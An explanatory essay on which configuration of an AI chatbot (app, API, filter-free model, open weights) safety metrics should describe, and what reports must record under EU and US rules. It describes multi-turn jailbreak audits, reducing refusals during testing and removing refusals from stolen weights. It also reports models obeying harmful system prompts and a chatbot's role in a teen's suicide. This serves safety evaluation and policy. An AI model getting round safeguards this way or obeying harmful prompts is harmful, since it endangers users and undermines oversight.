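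A tester who can't find out which reasoning setting an app uses can run the same prompts through the API at the lowest and highest levels available. If the two results are close, the setting probably doesn't explain the difference between the API and the app. If they are far apart, a score at the default setting is hard to interpret unless the tester knows which level that is. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison and found little effect, though only on tests of bias and sentence completion.

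## Which configuration should a safety metric describe, and what must its report state?

A safety metric should describe the configuration that the safety claim is about. A tester has to use ChatGPT to find out what a teenager might get from it, but needs the model with its protections removed to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights. Neither test can replace the other, so a published figure needs a record of the configuration tested. US and EU rules mostly don't require developers to publish that record.

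### Which configuration supports which claim?

| Claim | Configuration to test |
|---|---|
| What the public encounters | The consumer product as the company runs it, including its choice of model |
| What an app inherits if its developer adds nothing | The API as customers get it, with no system prompt or optional filters |
| The worst that someone could do through misuse or theft | The model without refusals or classifiers, with tools and plenty of reasoning |
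| What people who download an open model get | The weights, without the original developer's filters |

A test of the consumer product should leave the product's router, filters and default settings unchanged, but it can still miss part of what regular users experience. Steel and colleagues used new accounts with no earlier chats, but they warn that if a chatbot remembers a vulnerable teenager for weeks, it could deepen the teenager's dependence on it and tailor harmful content to them. A tester could study this by giving several accounts the same scripted history, although the test would take much longer.

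The main argument for testing the API is that nobody can test every app that other companies build on a model. Steel and colleagues treat the API as the minimum level of safety that all those apps inherit. But some companies' APIs include more safeguards than others. Google's Gemini API, for example, runs a child-safety classifier that the other APIs in their audit do not. A developer can also make an app less safe than the API with a harmful system prompt, as Anthropic found when early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 obeyed such prompts. An API result therefore supports a claim about apps whose developers add nothing, but it is only a starting point for assessing other apps.

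A high refusal rate offers little reassurance against someone who steals a model's weights, because the thief can train away the refusals and doesn't have to get past the company's classifiers, which run separately. A test for this threat should measure how much harm the model could help with once it no longer refuses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the guide, a tester measuring the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust the prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals, and should document each change and its effect on the results. A developer can go further and test a version that it never trained to refuse.

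For an open model, test results from the developer's own service can be misleading. DeepSeek's filters cut R1's unsafe answers to plain questions by about two thirds, but people who download the weights don't get those filters. Some people will also retrain the weights, so an open model needs a test with its refusals removed as well as a test of the unmodified weights. The developer should run this second test before release, because it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

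A safety figure measured on one configuration may not hold for another. In Steel and colleagues' ChatGPT tests, attacks succeeded 38% of the time in the app and 62% of the time through the API. Suppose a company builds a homework helper on the API model, GPT-5.3-chat, adds no protections and quotes the 38% to schools. If students tried 100 similar attacks, about 62 would succeed. The app's figure doesn't apply because the app mostly ran a smaller model and may have had protections that the homework helper lacks. An API figure isn't a safe upper limit for the app either, since attacks succeeded slightly more often in Gemini's app than through its API.

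A fair comparison between two models doesn't always require identical settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring answers the same way every time, but lets testers generate them differently depending on the test's purpose. To isolate the effect of a classifier, a tester should change only the classifier. To compare two consumer products, the tester should leave each with its own system prompt and filters, because users get the model with those in place. To compare the limits of two models' abilities, the tester should give each the prompts that work best for it.

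### The case for testing the product

Steel and colleagues argue that the deployed product is the right unit to regulate. They wrote their audit with Canada's Bill C-34 in mind. The bill, introduced in June 2026, would place safety duties directly on consumer chatbots. Meta AI is their best example, because a test of the model alone would have missed the classifier that stopped most of their attacks.

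They also argue that regulators need to measure the failures that competition doesn't correct. A chatbot that refuses too much loses users to its competitors, so companies have a reason to correct excessive caution. But a company rarely loses a customer because its chatbot harmed someone, and often nobody else finds out. This argument slightly understates the pressure on companies, because victims' families can sue. In January 2026, as the audit mentions, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a mother's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old, who had been in a relationship with a chatbot for months. However, a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is a reason to test products earlier.

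Another reason is practical. Steel and colleagues point out in a policy memo accompanying the audit that Canada can regulate the app and the API but not the model, because companies train the model abroad.

The drawback of a product test is that the company can change the tested combination of parts at any time. If the app resists an attack only because of a filter, the result doesn't show what would happen if the company loosened the filter or sold the same model to another business. A product test also doesn't cover employees' internal use of a model before release. Steel and colleagues call Canada's decision to regulate the deployed system "likely right" but not "the whole answer".

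### The case for giving testers an advantage

The METR evaluator who replied to Zvi Mowshowitz's post about o1 was concerned with a different problem, how to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. One successful prompt proves that a model can complete a dangerous task, but failed prompts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

A large number of failures doesn't solve this problem. If the true success rate were 1%, a tester who made 300 independent attempts would see no successes only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A tester who sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for attempts of the same kind. A user might think of a better prompt or write better agent software, and many more people will be trying after release.

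The evaluator proposed giving testers something that ordinary users don't have, such as a model without refusal training or permission to do a small amount of fine-tuning. OpenAI had done this in some of its early biology tests by giving experts a version that didn't refuse. The evaluator thought such large advantages were quite rare, for practical and economic reasons. Some testers now get them. SecureBio, for example, tested a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards.

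A developer could object that this kind of test leaves out the effect of its protections. With everything switched off, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would be rated equally dangerous because they have the same underlying model, even though Fable's classifiers divert hacking tasks to a weaker model. The objection is fair if someone uses the result to describe the public's risk, but much weaker if the question is how much damage would follow if the classifiers failed, since that determines how good the classifiers need to be.

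Testers with special access usually get a better estimate of the model's limit, but that estimate is still a lower bound. For example, o1 trailed o1-preview in data-science competitions even without its safety training.

### Does every update need a full retest?

Developers argue, as OpenAI did for o1, that small updates don't need a full retest. The best reason is that a retest can delay safety improvements. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant greatly improved the model's mental health score. Another month of outside testing would have kept the worse model in use for that month.

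Critics such as Mowshowitz reply that testing is meant to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, and results from a different checkpoint may not settle that. They are clearly right that a company shouldn't publish one checkpoint's results under another's name. But if only tests of the released model counted, developers would have less reason to run the tests that help them fix a model before release. Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 concerned a snapshot that the public never used, and Anthropic could act on problems of that kind only because testing had started early. Counting only tests of the released model would also exclude tests of versions without refusals, which companies don't normally release.

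A partial retest is a reasonable compromise as long as it reports each kind of harm separately. After Google updated Gemini Flash during Steel and colleagues' audit, the results for self-harm and bullying changed in opposite directions, which the overall attack success rate alone would not have shown.

Developers and testers have limited time, so much of this disagreement is about priorities. For a closed model, the most useful pair of results would come from running the same prompts on the consumer product as the company runs it and on the same checkpoint with the classifiers off. The first result estimates what users encounter, and the second shows how the model behaves without its filters. If the product routes users to several models, the developer should test each of them. Abilities such as hacking and weapons design also need testing on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because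 a single failure there could do the most damage.

### What EU rules require

The EU AI Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. Steel and colleagues cite the Act as an example of regulating the deployed system, but it also requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk to evaluate the models themselves, including with adversarial tests. It doesn't specify whether the classifiers should be on for these evaluations, which system prompt to use or how much reasoning to allow.

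The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more detailed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (that the results hold under real-world conditions) and reproducibility. It would be difficult to show external validity, or to let anyone reproduce a test, without recording the configuration.

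The Code also covers ordinary use and misuse. Companies that sign it agree to put as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and to match the tools and software they expect people to use with it. In a report to the EU's AI Office, they must describe the different versions of the model and provide the system prompt. This is the most specific requirement on configuration in any of the rules covered here, but the report is mainly for the regulator. Companies publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Code doesn't require them to state the configuration next to every public safety score.

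### What US rules and guidance require

California's SB 53 requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report when they release one. The report must include basic facts such as release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require the report to state the checkpoint tested, the system prompt, the classifiers or the reasoning setting, so a company could comply and still leave readers unable to tell which configuration produced a score.

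SB 53 also requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model. Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, but it can choose a lenient rule. Under such a rule, OpenAI's judgment that o1's last round of training was only incremental would be hard to challenge without scores from both checkpoints.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure, which in practice would have meant recording most of the configuration. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. The amended law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and neither requirement specifies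 which configuration they must test.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, writes voluntary guidance. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced draft practices for automated benchmark tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments. The draft has a section on analyzing and reporting results. The international guide for outside testers builds on the draft but leaves out tests of safeguards, including refusal tests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. The guide therefore doesn't cover refusal rates or attack success rates, the two most common safety measures, but its general advice that test conditions should reflect conditions of use would still apply well to both.

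NIST is also drafting templates for documenting AI. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed limiting the standard to datasets and models, leaving out systems, which include system prompts and classifiers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, asked for stronger guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The center also wanted NIST to clarify the word "robustness", which can mean either resistance to attack or consistent performance under different test conditions. A model that gives the same harmful answer every time would be robust only in the second sense.

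The resulting draft has a basic template and a more detailed default profile. In the basic template for models, NIST requires only enough information to identify the model, and evaluation results are optional. The default profile recommends including evaluation results, a version identifier and the ways people can access the model, such as cloud services and consumer products. However, a document can leave out recommended information and still conform, so a developer could meet the standard without publishing any safety results.

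The default profile requires every edition of a document to have its own identifier. OpenAI changed one of the jailbreak scores in the o1 system card without changing the date on the page. Separate identifiers would have let readers cite the edition they had read.

In August 2026, NIST published a draft that deals with whole systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. It describes a four-stage method that organizations can use to design their own tests, so two organizations could follow the method properly and still choose different configurations.

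### What published results leave out

Without a legal requirement, most published results come with few details about how the tester ran the model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each included the minimum information needed to repeat the test. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one item. For ordinary benchmarks, the minimum was only two settings, temperature and the maximum length of an answer.

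In 180 cases where developers and outside testers had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outside testers supplied 16.6% of them on average. The results came from leaderboards, testing software and contributions to a shared database. Developers may have published some of these settings in system cards that the database didn't capture, but someone using the database to compare models would not have had them.

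Readers also seldom have a second result to compare with the first. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Among 181 sets of results where several organizations had used the same metric, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of those differences may mean little.

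Other settings probably matter more for safety than the two in the minimum. Temperature made no significant difference in Wang and colleagues' checks, but Mock and colleagues' teen-safety prompt sharply reduced failures. A result could meet the minimum and count as reproducible without mentioning a system prompt or classifiers, yet another tester could follow the published settings exactly and get a very different refusal rate.

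Wang and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report state the access path and the context in which the system was running. They also advise researchers not to apply API results to a consumer product without evidence that the two behave alike. Reporting the access path would take almost no effort, because testers always know how they reached the model. But the access path alone wouldn't explain a gap like the one Steel and colleagues' audit found for ChatGPT, where the app also ran different models.

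The missing information often concerns the steps between the user and the model. Neumann and Singh call these steps the "middle layers" in *Caught in the Cascade*, and give the example of a user telling a mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. The memory function adds recent messages about deadlines and working late, so the chatbot applies its guidelines for problems at work. A safety filter then combines this information and treats the case as possible burnout. An audit of the model would show whether it can recognize distress, and an audit of the app would show the final response, but neither would show which step turned a brief remark about stress into an urgent case.

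The model's developer, the company that builds the chatbot, the clinicians who write its guidelines and the users who set their preferences each see mainly their own part of the process, so none of them can easily trace all of it. Neumann and Singh made their argument in a 2025 position paper, with an invented example and no measurements. Wang and colleagues later gave the argument some support when they tried and failed to reproduce the apps' scores through the API.

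### Could auditors see the rest?

Some of this information has to stay confidential. If a company published the exact threshold of its weapons classifier, attackers could use it to plan their prompts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that public disclosure isn't enough and that independent auditors need secure access to non-public information. It also warns against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole system or company.

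Steel and colleagues describe a case that shows why the whole company can matter. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT months earlier. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold for a "credible and imminent" threat. OpenAI later lowered that threshold. No refusal rate or attack success rate, in any configuration, would have revealed the problem, because the software had worked and the problem was in what people did afterward.

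Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess particular systems. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor who is told that a test used the production classifiers may have no way to be sure.

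They also want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. This suits AI products better than a fixed expiry date, because some models change within weeks and others run for months without an update. A finding about classifiers could expire when the company changes a threshold, even if the weights stay the same. But outsiders usually don't know when a company has made such a change, so the system would work only if companies had to report it or auditors could monitor the product continuously.

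### Testing an app without permission

Wang and colleagues note that a consumer product's terms of service may forbid automated use of the website, even for research, which is an obstacle for outside testers who don't have the company's cooperation. They released their testing tool anyway, with guidance on following the terms and the law. To avoid overloading the services, they sent no more than 150 prompts in any three hours and paused for two hours whenever they reached a company's limit. At that pace, the 1,055 attempts needed to detect a rise in the attack success rate from 5% to 8% would take about 21 hours for each version of the product. An API test of the same size could finish much sooner.

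The easiest configuration to test is often not the one most people use. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict automated access, since spammers and people copying a model's answers use the same techniques as researchers. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbors to protect people who test in good faith and follow established practices.

Even with legal protection, a tester who sends hundreds of harmful prompts could trigger OpenAI's stricter setting for high-risk accounts and stop getting what the public gets. OpenAI could exempt registered research accounts, but it would then know which requests came from testers and could treat them differently. Auditors would need to repeat some prompts from ordinary accounts to check whether it did.

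### A record for one published figure

A short table next to a safety metric could contain most of what readers need. This one describes the ChatGPT app's result in Steel and colleagues' audit.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Result | 23 of 60 attacks succeeded (38%; rough 95% confidence interval 27–51%) |
| Claim it supports | What a determined attacker could get from the free ChatGPT app |
| Dates | May and June 2026 |
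| Checkpoint | GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and GPT-5.5 7%; exact checkpoints unknown |
| Access path | Consumer website, operated by browser automation |
| Account, memory and tools | New free account with no earlier chats; the app's own tools |
| System prompt | OpenAI's own; text unknown |
| Safety classifiers | Whatever OpenAI had running; details unknown |
| Reasoning setting | Left to the app; level unknown |
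| Attack | An open-source model moved from a harmless topic toward one of ten harmful goals over up to 20 turns, in English and French, with three runs of each combination |
| Grading | A judge model from outside the tested companies; success meant no refusal and at least 4 out of 5 for both convincingness and detail, at any point in the conversation |
| No longer valid if | OpenAI changes the models, system prompt, classifiers or default settings |

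The attack and grading rows aren't part of the configuration, but a reader needs them to tell whether another tester used a harder test.

OpenAI could fill in the unknown items without publishing its system prompt or the details of its classifiers. NIST's default profile for models includes an optional cryptographic signature, which lets people check that they have the same version of a file. A company could apply the same idea to the rest of the configuration by publishing a short code calculated from the checkpoint, system prompt, classifier settings and reasoning level. The code would change whenever any of these changed, but it wouldn't reveal their contents. If the system prompt contained the date or the user's name, the company would leave those out of the calculation. Two testers who recorded the same code would know they had tested the same configuration.
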